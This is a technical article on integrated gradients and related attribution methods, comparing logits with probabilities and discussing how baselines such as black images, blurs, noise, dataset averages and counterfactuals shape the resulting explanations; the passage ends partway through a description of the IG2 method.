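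Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, suggest the logarithm of the probability as an alternative to logits and plain probabilities. Like the probability, it is unaffected by terms shared by all the logits, and for the correct class it is the negative of the loss that classifiers are usually trained to minimise. In their preliminary tests, it mostly gave heatmaps much like those for the probability. A near-zero output would be the wrong condition for a baseline here, because the logarithm is zero when the probability is 1. In the example with 1,000 classes, the logarithm rises from −6.9 at the baseline to about 0 at the input, and the attributions are 4.6 and 2.3.

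### The case for logits

Logits remain popular with good reason, because strong evidence may add nothing to a probability that is already close to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a single-output classifier whose logit is $x_1 + x_2$, using a baseline of zeros. For the input (50, 0), the probability rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and the attributions are 0.5 and 0. For the input (100, 100), the probability rises by almost the same amount, and the attributions are 0.25 and 0.25. The first feature adds twice as much to the logit in the second case but gets half the attribution. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit because this would mislead anyone comparing attributions across inputs.

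The ceiling also determines which part of the path matters. In the two-class version of the worked example, 90% of the rise in probability happens on the first fifth of the line. With 1,000 classes, the middle 90% of the rise happens between $\alpha = 0.27$ and $\alpha = 0.66$. The logit rises at the same rate all the way. This does no harm there, because the features' relative effects are the same everywhere on the line, but they usually vary. Change the class-1 logit to $10x_1 + 10x_2^2$, where the second feature starts with no effect and gains influence along the way:

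| Explained output | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Class-1 logit | 10 | 10 |
| Probability, 1,000 classes | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Probability, 2 classes | 0.41 | 0.09 |

With two classes, the probability almost reaches 1 before the second feature has much influence. With 1,000 classes, it starts to rise later on the path, when the two features have similar effects. So the number of classes can change how the attribution is split between the features as well as its total, even with the same logits, baseline and input.

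Image classifiers show the same concentration, since their scores tend to level off while the photograph is still dark. For the reflex camera, Sundararajan and colleagues found far larger gradients at low brightness than near the full image. The most important pixels lay on the camera while the image was dark, and the region above it gained importance only later. They regard the early gradients as the main drivers of the score, but this means that most of the attribution comes from very dark images. Sarpong and Commey warn that the first stretch of a path from a zero baseline lies outside the training data, so training doesn't constrain the gradients there. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues presume that the training set contains some dark images, which would make the problem less serious.

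Switching to logits does not remove saturation, since the Inception network's logits level off too. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how this affects attributions for the logit, using three ImageNet classifiers, 2,500 validation images and a baseline of zeros. For each image, they split the path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its total change. For Inception-v3, this point came at $\alpha = 0.28$ on average. The attributions from the rest of the path were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the part before the split, even though the logit changed little there. The ratio was about 1.8 for ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

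This is compatible with completeness. The contributions from the flat part add up to only 10% of the change in the logit because large positive and negative amounts cancel. They also look like noise. When Miglani and colleagues deleted pixels in order of importance, the ranking from the rising part alone predicted the effect on the output best, followed by ordinary integrated gradients and then the flat part alone. Their scores for Inception-v3 were 0.284, 0.249 and 0.157, where higher is better.

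Explaining the probability instead of the logit can reduce the noise from plateaus. Softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25 and falls to about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. It therefore shrinks the noisy gradients greatly on a plateau where the network is nearly certain, but much less on one at a middling probability. TensorFlow's tutorial on integrated gradients has an example of the second kind. It explains the softmax probability of "fireboat" for a photograph, using a black baseline and an Inception network with 1,001 classes. The probability levels off at about 40% between $\alpha = 0.6$ and 1, where $p(1-p)$ is 0.24. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the path before trusting the attributions, which would reveal both kinds of plateau.

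### Probabilities or logits?

Lerma and Lucas favour applying path methods to probabilities rather than logits. One of their arguments is that two networks with identical probabilities can have different logits, so integrated gradients applied to logits would depend on how the network is built. This assumes that the network's output is the probability. If the output is the logit, the two networks are different functions and no axiom is violated. Their argument from training is stronger. Training compares probabilities with the correct labels, and the effect of a feature on the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. Getting the same information from logits requires the logits of all classes. They accept that logits may be better for methods such as Grad-CAM, which take the gradient at a single point, where the gradient of the probability may have vanished.

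*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found roughly the reverse. In its tests, methods that integrate gradients did better on logits, and the Grad-CAM family did better on probabilities. Explaining logits also helped the integration methods locate the relevant region. A backdoor is a planted pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer, so the region that attributions should highlight is known. The benchmark tests whether a method finds the right pixels, not whether its attributions add up to something meaningful, and neither result settles the choice between logits and probabilities for every use.

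Raw logits often work in practice despite the theory, and Srinivas and Fleuret offer a possible explanation. They suggest that a logit can also measure how typical an image is of its class, and that its gradients look sensible to the extent that this measure fits the real data. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training a network to improve the fit. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, although accuracy dropped from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the fit worse had the opposite effect on the gradients. If they are right, a clean heatmap for a logit may reflect what the class looks like more than how the network distinguishes it from other classes.

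Current practice is divided, with TensorFlow's tutorial explaining a probability, while *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) computes integrated gradients for the logit of an output token. For a softmax classifier with many classes, the near-zero argument is a reason to explain the probability, unless saturation along the path hides relevant features. Someone who prefers logits is better off with centred logits or a logit difference, but shouldn't then treat a near-zero value as a sign that the attributions divide up the score.

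### A near-zero score does not mean an empty input

Even for probabilities, a near-zero output does not guarantee a good baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample in which a tiny, carefully designed perturbation to a photograph of a microscope brings the score for "elephant" to zero. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered imperceptibly to control the network's output. As a baseline for explaining a photograph of an elephant, it meets the near-zero condition, and the attributions add up to the elephant score. But the attributions are based on a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the elephant with a microscope, so traces of the microscope can show up in the explanation.

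With 1,000 classes, the perturbation is hardly needed, because an ordinary photograph of a microscope will usually have a near-zero score for "elephant" already. Adversarial perturbation can also produce a misleading baseline if it is applied to the elephant photograph itself until the elephant score is near zero. The two images look identical to a person, and the attributions still add up to the elephant score. But each pixel's attribution is proportional to the difference between the two images at that pixel, so the explanation describes how the perturbation lowered the score and has little to do with what makes the animal recognisable.

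Sundararajan and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, that the baseline should carry no signal, so that the attributions reflect features of the input and not of the baseline. A baseline that meets only the first requirement can still be useful. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) describe a baseline only as an image for which the prediction is close to zero, and note that people choose black images because they often meet this condition. For a classifier that detects smiles, they edit the photograph with a generative model until the probability of a smile is about zero, which gives a baseline that is a complete face without a smile. In their example, the editing also changed the eyes and a hair clip slightly, but the attributions were concentrated on the teeth and the tip of the nose. Attributions relative to this baseline show which features make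 the face count as smiling, whereas those relative to a black image would also include the features that make it a face.

Output can still be a reasonable way to choose between baselines that are plausible for other reasons. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared several baselines for a text classifier and plotted the output at each against text length. A baseline of mask tokens, which stand in for hidden words, gave fairly constant output across lengths, but the all-zero baseline did better at every length. The study chose zeros partly for this reason and partly because of tests that removed or kept the highest-ranked words.

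## What it means for a feature to be absent

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) ask for a baseline that has a near-zero score and conveys "a complete absence of signal". For object recognition, they suggest a black image, because it contains no objects. Running the network once on the baseline $x'$ is enough to check that the score $f(x')$ is near zero. But whether the signal is absent depends on what the values in $x'$ represent, which can't be determined from the network's output.

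An input can meet one condition without the other. The perturbed microscope scored near zero for "elephant" but was full of signal. Cui and Fan (2026) show the reverse case in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They gave a completely black image to DETR, an object detector that returns a box and a class score for each object, and it still returned boxes and class scores. They argue that one condition defines the baseline by the model's output and the other by its input, and that the two hardly ever agree in a detector. The conflict rarely shows in softmax classifiers, but a detector's box coordinates don't pass through a softmax.

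Cui and Fan would therefore choose the baseline from the input alone. They allow any image, as long as the user treats the attributions as explaining a difference, but they recommend black because they believe people and networks both perceive images relative to it. This is doubtful, at least for people, since someone describing a printed page describes the black letters and not the white paper.

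### Absence in games and in networks

Integrated gradients comes from cooperative game theory, where absence is easy to define. A game assigns a value to every group of players, such as the profit a group of partners would make. A player's contribution to a group is the group's value with the player minus its value without the player. An absent player is not in the group, and nothing has to take the player's place.

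A network that takes ten inputs can't run on nine, so an absent feature still needs some value. One option is to train a separate model for every subset of the features, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) lists earlier work that did this. Ten features would require 1,024 models, most of which are not the model whose prediction needs explaining. Sundararajan and Najmi instead set each absent feature to its baseline value.

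Other ways of filling in an absent feature's value can give very different answers. Take $f = x_1x_2$ again, and suppose both features are 0 in half of the data and both are 1 in the other half. What is the output when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ is absent?

- With a fixed baseline value of 0 for $x_2$, the output is 0.
- Averaging over all values of $x_2$ in the data gives 0.5.
- Averaging only over the cases where $x_1 = 1$ gives 1, because $x_2$ is always 1 in those cases.

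Sarpong and Commey point out that the two kinds of averaging agree only if the features are independent. The last option mixes facts about the data into an explanation of the model, though it may look like the most faithful version of "not knowing $x_2$". Sundararajan and Najmi tried it on a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. All seven still got non-zero attributions because they were correlated with features the model did use.

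Integrated gradients also requires that values between the baseline and the input make sense as partial presence. Sundararajan and Najmi show why by dividing each feature's change into $m$ small steps and treating each step as a separate player. For a smooth function, the Shapley values of these players (the average value each adds, over all orders in which they can join) approach integrated gradients as $m$ grows. Half of a demand in cost sharing is a smaller demand, and a pixel halfway between black and its own colour is a darker pixel, which is at least close to a half-present one, but many features have no such scale between absent and present.

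In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call it a significant theoretical flaw that baseline values are used without checking whether they represent absence. They propose testing whether a baseline value removes the causal patterns that a network has encoded, and learning values that remove them.

### A blood sugar of zero

People often use a baseline that sets every feature to zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows how this can go wrong with a model that predicts patients' health risks and has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so it doesn't represent a missing measurement. If a patient had a reading of zero, integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give blood sugar no importance, because the reading equals its baseline value.

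The zero baseline also distorts the explanations for living patients. Suppose the risk depends only on blood sugar $s$, in milligrams per decilitre, and is $|s - 90|/90$ for readings up to 180. It is 0 at the healthy value of 90 and 1 at zero. With a single feature, the attribution is the risk at the reading minus the risk at the baseline:

| Patient's blood sugar | Attribution from baseline 0 | Attribution from baseline 90 |
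|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 45 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | −1 | 0 |

A blood sugar reading of 45 is dangerously low, but relative to a baseline of zero it counts as lowering the risk, since 45 is safer than 0. A baseline of 90 gives more sensible attributions, but it doesn't represent a missing reading either, because knowing that a patient's blood sugar is normal is itself information.

### Features at their baseline value get nothing

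Any baseline has this fault, because the formula multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$. A feature at its baseline value therefore gets zero attribution, however steep the gradient. With a black baseline, no black pixel can get any attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, in which the black parts of the animal don't show up in the attributions. A white baseline has the same effect on white pixels, as does a baseline of any other colour on pixels of that colour. Pixels close to the baseline colour also get less attribution. With a black baseline and the same average gradient, a pixel with a brightness of 0.1 gets one ninth of the attribution of a pixel with a brightness of 0.9. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) calls this the zero-baseline insensitivity problem.

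The zeros can also mislead people who test attribution methods. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained digit classifier with random ones, layer by layer, and found that the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions barely changed (the rank correlation stayed close to 1), as if the attributions had nothing to do with what the network had learned. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, traced much of this to the black baseline. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, and all of them get zero from any network, so two rankings agree on most of the image regardless of the weights. When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 after the output layer's weights were randomized.

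The correlation didn't fall further because, with a black baseline, each attribution is the pixel's value times an average gradient, and the pixel values are the same for both networks. Even with random gradients in both, the correlation was 0.42 on average. It dropped to zero when Sundararajan and Taly used all the pixels and kept the attributions' signs, which the original test had discarded. Their reply covers one method and one dataset, and they say it doesn't show that attributions are trustworthy.

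Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any feature whose value equals the baseline. The usual defence is that the baseline marks what is missing, and missing features should get no credit. This is a good defence if the baseline value can only mean absence, as with a count of how often a word occurs in a document. Even then, the attributions cover only what the present features contributed. The gaps on the left side of a handwritten 3 distinguish it from an 8, but they get no attribution with a black baseline because they are black themselves.

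The defence also works if someone leaves a feature out on purpose. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant. A baseline that matches the applicant on everything they can't change, such as age, restricts the attributions to things they can change, such as getting a high school diploma. Age then gets zero because it is the same in the baseline and the input, though it may still have influenced the decision. In the $x_1x_2$ example with the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ gets zero, but $x_2$ would have had no effect if $x_1$ had been 0.

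The defence fails when the baseline value can also be content, as with the black of the whale or a blood sugar of zero. In photographs, any colour can be content. Black may be part of an animal in one place and an unlit corner in another, and a black baseline treats both as missing.

### Five baselines for images

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* therefore compares a constant colour with four alternatives. Each fills in missing pixels differently, which determines how far a pixel of a given brightness is from its baseline. In the table, brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the last three columns give the size of $x_i - x'_i$. For the two kinds of noise, this size is averaged over random draws.

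| Baseline | Stand-in for a missing pixel | Black pixel | Mid-grey pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Maximum distance | 0 or 1, whichever is further away | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blurred | Average of the surrounding pixels | 0 in an even area | 0 in an even area | 0 in an even area |
| Uniform noise | Any value, all equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | Its own value plus a small random error | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

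Using a black baseline means assuming that dark areas carry no information, and it favours bright pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of noise also contains no objects, but that a black image may show edges more cleanly.

The **maximum distance** baseline sets every pixel as far as possible from its actual value, so no pixel equals its baseline and pixels of any colour can receive attribution. But this baseline doesn't represent missing information, because it is a harsh negative of the photograph and still contains much of the original. The attributions therefore reflect how the photograph differs from its negative, and they are biased towards very dark and very bright pixels over mid-grey ones.

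**Blurring** treats fine detail as the missing information. The idea comes from Fong and Vedaldi, who deleted parts of images by blurring them. It is intuitive because people see a blurred picture when they can't make something out. But the overall colours and layout survive, so the attributions concentrate on edges and texture. The inside of a large, evenly coloured object gets almost no attribution, whatever its colour. Someone also has to choose the strength of the blur, which determines how much detail counts as missing.

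With a **uniform noise** baseline, a missing pixel could have any value, regardless of its neighbours. This avoids favouring one colour, but some baseline pixels will be close to the actual values by chance. Those pixels get almost no attribution, which leaves random speckles in the map. Averaging the attributions over many random baselines reduces the speckles.

A **Gaussian noise** baseline is the photograph with a random error added to each pixel, so using it means assuming that each pixel's value is roughly known. If the errors are small, the baseline is still a recognisable photograph with almost the same output, and the attributions describe the network only near the input, much as the plain gradient does. No brightness level is favoured in this case, but the sign of each pixel's difference from the input is random, so a single draw gives a noisy map. If the errors are large, the baseline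 approaches uniform noise.

### Shifting the inputs

A black baseline isn't always a vector of zeros. Many image classifiers first subtract the average colour from every photograph, so a vector of zeros represents a plain image in that colour. Medical data is often centred in a similar way, and a blood sugar value of zero then represents the average level rather than no sugar in the blood.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this into an experiment. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then they built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. It needed no training. A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$ before its ReLU. If every input shifts by $m$, changing the constant $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$ cancels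 the shift:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks therefore have the same weights, the same gradients and the same output for every digit. But integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros produced different heatmaps for them. A linear model with two pixels shows why. Suppose the first network computes $2x_1 - x_2$ for an image with a white pixel $x_1 = 1$ and a black pixel $x_2 = 0$. The output is 2, and the attributions from a zero baseline are 2 and 0. The second network computes $2x_1 - x_2 + 1$ for the same image, with the pixel values shifted to 0 and −1. The output is still 2, but the attributions are now 0 and 1. All the credit has moved from the white pixel to the black one because zero now represents white.

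Kindermans and colleagues got identical heatmaps when they used the smallest pixel value in the data as the baseline, since this value shifts along with the data. This baseline failed too when they shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps. They also computed a shift that made the heatmap for a digit look like a hand-drawn cat. It changed each pixel by at most 0.3, so the digit remained visible. They point out that a person would notice a cat in a heatmap but might miss a similar manipulation in an audio or text model.

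The experiment shows that fixed rules such as "always use zeros" or "always use the smallest value" are unreliable. It is less damaging to integrated gradients itself, which satisfies the axiom about changes of units that Sundararajan and Najmi call affine scale invariance. A shift in the input therefore makes no difference if the baseline shifts with it. In the checkerboard example, using a black image plus the checkerboard as the baseline restores the original attributions. Someone who knows how the data was prepared can therefore undo the problem, but they must also know which physical state the baseline represents. Describing a baseline as "zero" is adequate only if the encoding is also known.

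### Baselines and paths unlike the training data

An image without any signal is unlike the photographs in a training set, which all show something, so training hardly constrains the model's gradients near it. According to *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, the standard zero baseline often causes artifacts or misses relevant features when it is far from the data.

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar worry about Shapley–Shubik, whose paths run through odd mixtures of baseline and input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* extends it to integrated gradients, since blends of two images generally don't resemble training images either. Sundararajan and Najmi, comparing integrated gradients with a generalised Shapley–Shubik, note that the line from a black image passes only through darker copies of the photograph, which are more realistic than a photograph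 with some of its pixels blacked out. They are right about black baselines, but the line from a noise image or a second photograph passes through something more like a double exposure.

Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, measured how much this matters for a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. Each variant's value is the number of copies of the alternative version a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and the network turns this value into a learned vector. None of the three values means "absent", since 0 stands for two copies of the reference version. Niwarthana and colleagues therefore used the genotype of a real healthy person as the baseline. But a straight line between two people's vectors still passes through combinations that nobody carries, so their alternative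 path goes from the baseline to the patient through the genotypes of other people in the data, in about four short hops on average.

| | Straight line | Path through real genotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the points on the path (integrated negative log-likelihood) | 41.7 | 12.3 |
| Average size of the gradient | 2.81 | 1.12 |
| Variance of the gradient from step to step | 0.87 | 0.09 |

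The two paths ranked the variants differently, with a rank correlation of 0.41 and 38% overlap among the top 100. A path with reversals can credit a variant that has the same value at both ends, so Niwarthana and colleagues exclude detours that change such a variant and use the straight line if no other route is left.

They also caution that leaving the data isn't harmful in itself, since every path in a space with many dimensions does so and attributions are often adequate anyway. To support this, they planted 30 causal variants in simulated data for 2,000 people and scored how well each method found them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is 0.018. When the variants' effects simply added up, the straight line scored 0.61 and the detour 0.62. When the variants interacted, the scores were 0.31 and 0.57. With 200 people, roughly the size of the real study, the scores fell to 0.11 and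 0.19, so the rankings for real patients are weak evidence about individual variants. The people who proposed the new path ran these simulations, but the results suggest that the objection matters mainly for networks with strong interactions between features.

A real person's genotype is a realistic baseline, but it contains a lot of signal. The attributions then describe how the patient differs from that particular person, and they change with the choice of person. Across five healthy people used as baselines, the ranks of the top 100 variants had a standard deviation of about 260 places with the straight-line path and about 120 with the detour.

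## Averaging over baselines and choosing a contrast

The ranking of genetic variants depended on which healthy person supplied the baseline. An obvious remedy is to use many people as baselines and average the attributions. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed a general version of this, called expected gradients, in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. They argue that people often choose a single baseline arbitrarily, and that averaging over a whole dataset is a way to model not knowing a feature's value.

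### Expected gradients

Let $D$ be the reference distribution, a probability distribution over baselines, which is usually the training data. Expected gradients attributes to feature $i$ the amount

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random baselines $x'$ from $D$ and random numbers $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Averaging over $\alpha$ alone gives the integrated gradients for one baseline, so the formula is just integrated gradients averaged over $D$. A program estimates it in three steps:

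1. Draw a baseline $x'$ from the dataset and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ and multiply each slope by $x_i - x'_i$.
3. Repeat this many times and average the products.

Each draw takes one gradient, because the program doesn't have to finish the integral for one baseline before starting the next. Integrating properly from 200 baselines with 50 points each would take 10,000 gradients. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for the heatmaps in their paper.

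Sampling introduces random error. Take $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with a reference distribution in which half the baselines are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The exact attributions are 0.25 each, since the first baseline gives 0.5 to each feature and the second gives 0. But a single draw of a baseline and a point on the path can give anything between 0 and 1. After 100 draws, the standard error is about 0.03, or 13% of the attribution, and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 draws.

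Erion and colleagues could tolerate much more noise than this because they mainly wanted to use attributions during training. They added a term to the training loss that penalised attributions with unwanted properties, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. One draw per training example was enough because the errors average out over many training steps.

Completeness carries over from integrated gradients. For each baseline, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and the sum of averages is the average of the sums:

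$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x) - f(x')\big] = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x')\big]$$

The total attribution is the output at the input minus the average output over the reference distribution. In the example, this is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Averaging the baselines first would give a different answer. The average of (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), and integrated gradients from there gives 0.375 to each feature, because the output at the average baseline is 0.25, not 0.5.

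Erion and colleagues also compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 benchmark metrics for synthetic data. Expected gradients did better on 17, typically by about 2%. The reported p-value is 0.00007, but the test treats the metrics as independent trials, even though they are closely related ways of masking features in the same data.

### What happens to the zeros

With a single baseline, any feature at its baseline value gets zero attribution. Averaging softens this, because a feature rarely has the same value in every baseline. Suppose a network simply adds up the brightness of three pixels, and the image has one black, one mid-grey and one white pixel:

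| Baseline | Black pixel | Mid-grey pixel | White pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| White image | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Average of the two | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The black pixel now gets an attribution, but the mid-grey pixel no longer does. In any linear model, expected gradients gives feature $i$ its coefficient times the difference between $x_i$ and the feature's average in the reference distribution. A feature therefore gets zero attribution at its average value instead of at the baseline value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates the same effect with a linear model and a single baseline of average values, where a person of average height and weight gets zero attribution for both.

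In a nonlinear model, a feature at its average value can still get a nonzero attribution. In the blood sugar model, for example, the risk is $|s - 90|/90$. With three patients' readings of 80, 90 and 100 as baselines, a patient with a reading of 90 gets attributions of −0.11, 0 and −0.11, which average to −0.07. The average reading is also the safest one, so it counts as lowering the risk slightly. A patient with a reading of 45 gets an average attribution of 0.43, which has the right sign, unlike the −0.5 from a baseline of zero.

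### The same choice in Shapley methods

Random Baseline Shapley is closely related to expected gradients but doesn't use gradients. It averages Baseline Shapley attributions over baselines drawn from a distribution. Baseline Shapley is Sundararajan and Najmi's name for Shapley–Shubik, the method that changes features one at a time, when the baseline can be any input. Like those of expected gradients, the attributions from Random Baseline Shapley add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x')]$, so both methods explain the same difference if they use the same reference distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest the random version when no single baseline is compelling.

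The two methods can still give the inputs different shares of the difference. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley agree for every baseline. But for $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Averaging over baselines doesn't remove such differences in general.

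Random Baseline Shapley also works for models without useful gradients, such as decision trees. According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), a program doesn't need to compute Shapley values separately for each baseline. It can first average the model's outputs over the baselines, for each combination of present and absent features, and then compute the Shapley values once. This gives the same average attributions but doesn't produce the attributions for individual baselines, which can be worth having.

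### The reference population is part of the question

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, treat the reference distribution as part of the user's question. They draw on the argument from psychology that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so it makes sense to use A− essays as references rather than all essays. A reference then doesn't have to be empty or neutral, because the attributions are only meant to explain how the input differs from it.

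They demonstrate this on a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. It gave a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, which was too high for a loan under a rule that accepts the 15% of applications with the lowest risk. Merrick and Taly computed Shapley attributions for this score relative to all applicants and relative to accepted applicants only:

| | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
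|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Both columns are correct. Apart from rounding, the attributions in each add up to 0.28 minus the average score. Income, credit score and debt seem irrelevant relative to all applicants, but each raised the applicant's risk relative to the people who got a loan. Someone who wants to know why the lender refused this application needs the comparison with people who got a loan, because the lender refused most applicants.

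Merrick and Taly also warn that an average can hide what the individual comparisons show. A model of bicycle hire predicted 210 rentals for a certain hour. The hour of the day had the largest attribution in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but its average attribution was only 3, against 47 for temperature, because its positive and negative attributions mostly cancelled.

With 100 random references, the 95% confidence interval for the hour ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the whole test set, the interval shrank to between 0 and 5.1. Expected gradients has the same problems because it also averages over random references. Reporting how much the attributions vary between baselines would show both the cancellation and the random error.

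Grouping the references can reveal attributions that are obscured by averaging. A model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year gave an educated person a surprisingly low prediction, but education had an average attribution of only −0.01. Merrick and Taly grouped references with similar attributions into five clusters. In one cluster, with 2.1% of the references, education had an attribution of −0.47. Another cluster, with 55% of the references, consisted of people much like the one being explained, and they contributed almost nothing to any attribution.

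### A population is still a choice

Averaging over baselines arguably only moves the arbitrary choice from a point to a distribution, and the income model supports this objection. Capital gains got an attribution of −0.03 relative to the people in the data, but −0.79 relative to a uniform distribution, in which every possible value is equally likely. The person had no capital gains, like over 90% of people in the data, but a uniform distribution almost never produces a value of exactly zero, so the second attribution compared this person with hypothetical people who almost all had capital gains.

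Using the training data doesn't settle which baselines to use either, because the mix of examples depends on how someone collected them. In the $x_1x_2$ example, raising the share of (0, 0) baselines from 50% to 90% raises each attribution from 0.25 to 0.45, though neither the model nor the input has changed. A company that added thousands of cat photographs to its reference set would get different explanations for its dog photographs, even without retraining the network.

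*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) defends averaging by arguing that the average output is a more intuitive reference than the output at some auxiliary input, which can be arbitrary. This is convincing for a model that predicts salaries, where people understand "more than the average salary", but less so for a classifier with a decision threshold. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* objects that a baseline taken from the dataset doesn't let the user set the reference output, which matters when decisions depend on a particular value. One possible response is to restrict the reference distribution to inputs with a neutral prediction.

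The objection is right that a choice remains, but that choice is usually easier to discuss. People can argue about whether a refused applicant should be compared with accepted applicants, and check whether the sample represents accepted applicants. It is much harder to argue about whether an income of zero represents missing information. The gain is smaller for photographs, because comparing a picture with a random sample of ImageNet doesn't answer any question people ask about that picture.

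### Background events in particle physics

Particle physics has an unusually clear reference population. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish signal events, collisions that produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks, from background events, which known processes produce far more often. Its inputs included momenta, masses and the distances between particles.

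A vector of zeros makes little sense as a baseline here. Some of these quantities can never be zero, so no real collision looks like that vector, and for a rotation angle between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, zero is a direction like any other. Physicists want to know what distinguishes the signal from the background, so Bardhan and colleagues used background events as baselines. They simulated ten background processes, took about 20 events from each, and averaged the attributions for 5,000 signal events over these 200 baselines. They weighted the processes equally in one version and according to how often each occurs in the collider in another.

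To compare the baselines, they retrained the network on only the $k$ features with the highest attributions. Both averaged baselines led to higher accuracy than the zero baseline until $k$ reached about 15. The frequency-weighted baseline did slightly better than the equally weighted one. It also gave low ranks to the masses of reconstructed particle jets. These masses don't separate signal from background well, but they were among the top five features for the other two baselines.

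This is good evidence that background events help find features that separate the classes, but weaker evidence about the original network, because a retrained network can use the features differently. Bardhan and colleagues also tried an ablation test but found no clear pattern, mainly because many features contained overlapping information. They studied only one classification task, though the reasons against a zero baseline apply to many scientific datasets.

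### Baselines from another class

The baselines so far don't depend on the individual input. We can also construct a baseline for each input by changing the input until the network assigns it to a different class. The attributions then explain why the network chose the original class rather than the new one.

An **adversarial baseline** is the input with the smallest change that makes the network predict another class. A **boundary baseline** is the nearest point at which the network is undecided between two classes. A **generated counterfactual** is a realistic edit of the input made by a generative model. For example, Sobieski and Biecek removed the smile from a face.

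All three deliberately drop the requirement that a baseline contain no signal. In a realistic counterfactual, the features that both classes share stay the same, so they get no attribution, as the question requires.

A linear example shows how the baseline changes the attributions. Suppose the logit difference between two classes is $10x_1 + 5x_2$ and the input is (1.5, 0), where the difference is 15. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions are 15 and 0. With the nearest point on the decision boundary, (0.3, −0.6), as the baseline, they are 12 and 3. The second feature now gets credit despite being zero, because lowering it would help to change the decision.

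The ratio of 12 to 3 is the ratio of the squared coefficients. Each coefficient enters once as the slope and again through the choice of baseline, which is furthest from the input along the features with the steepest slopes. This tends to make heatmaps sharper, but it also counts the network's sensitivity to a feature twice.

Zhuo and Ge (2024) make this double counting the basis of a method called *IG2*, short for "integrated gradient on iterative gradient path". It constructs the baseline and the path together:

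1. Pick a reference image from another class, such as a photograph of a different animal.
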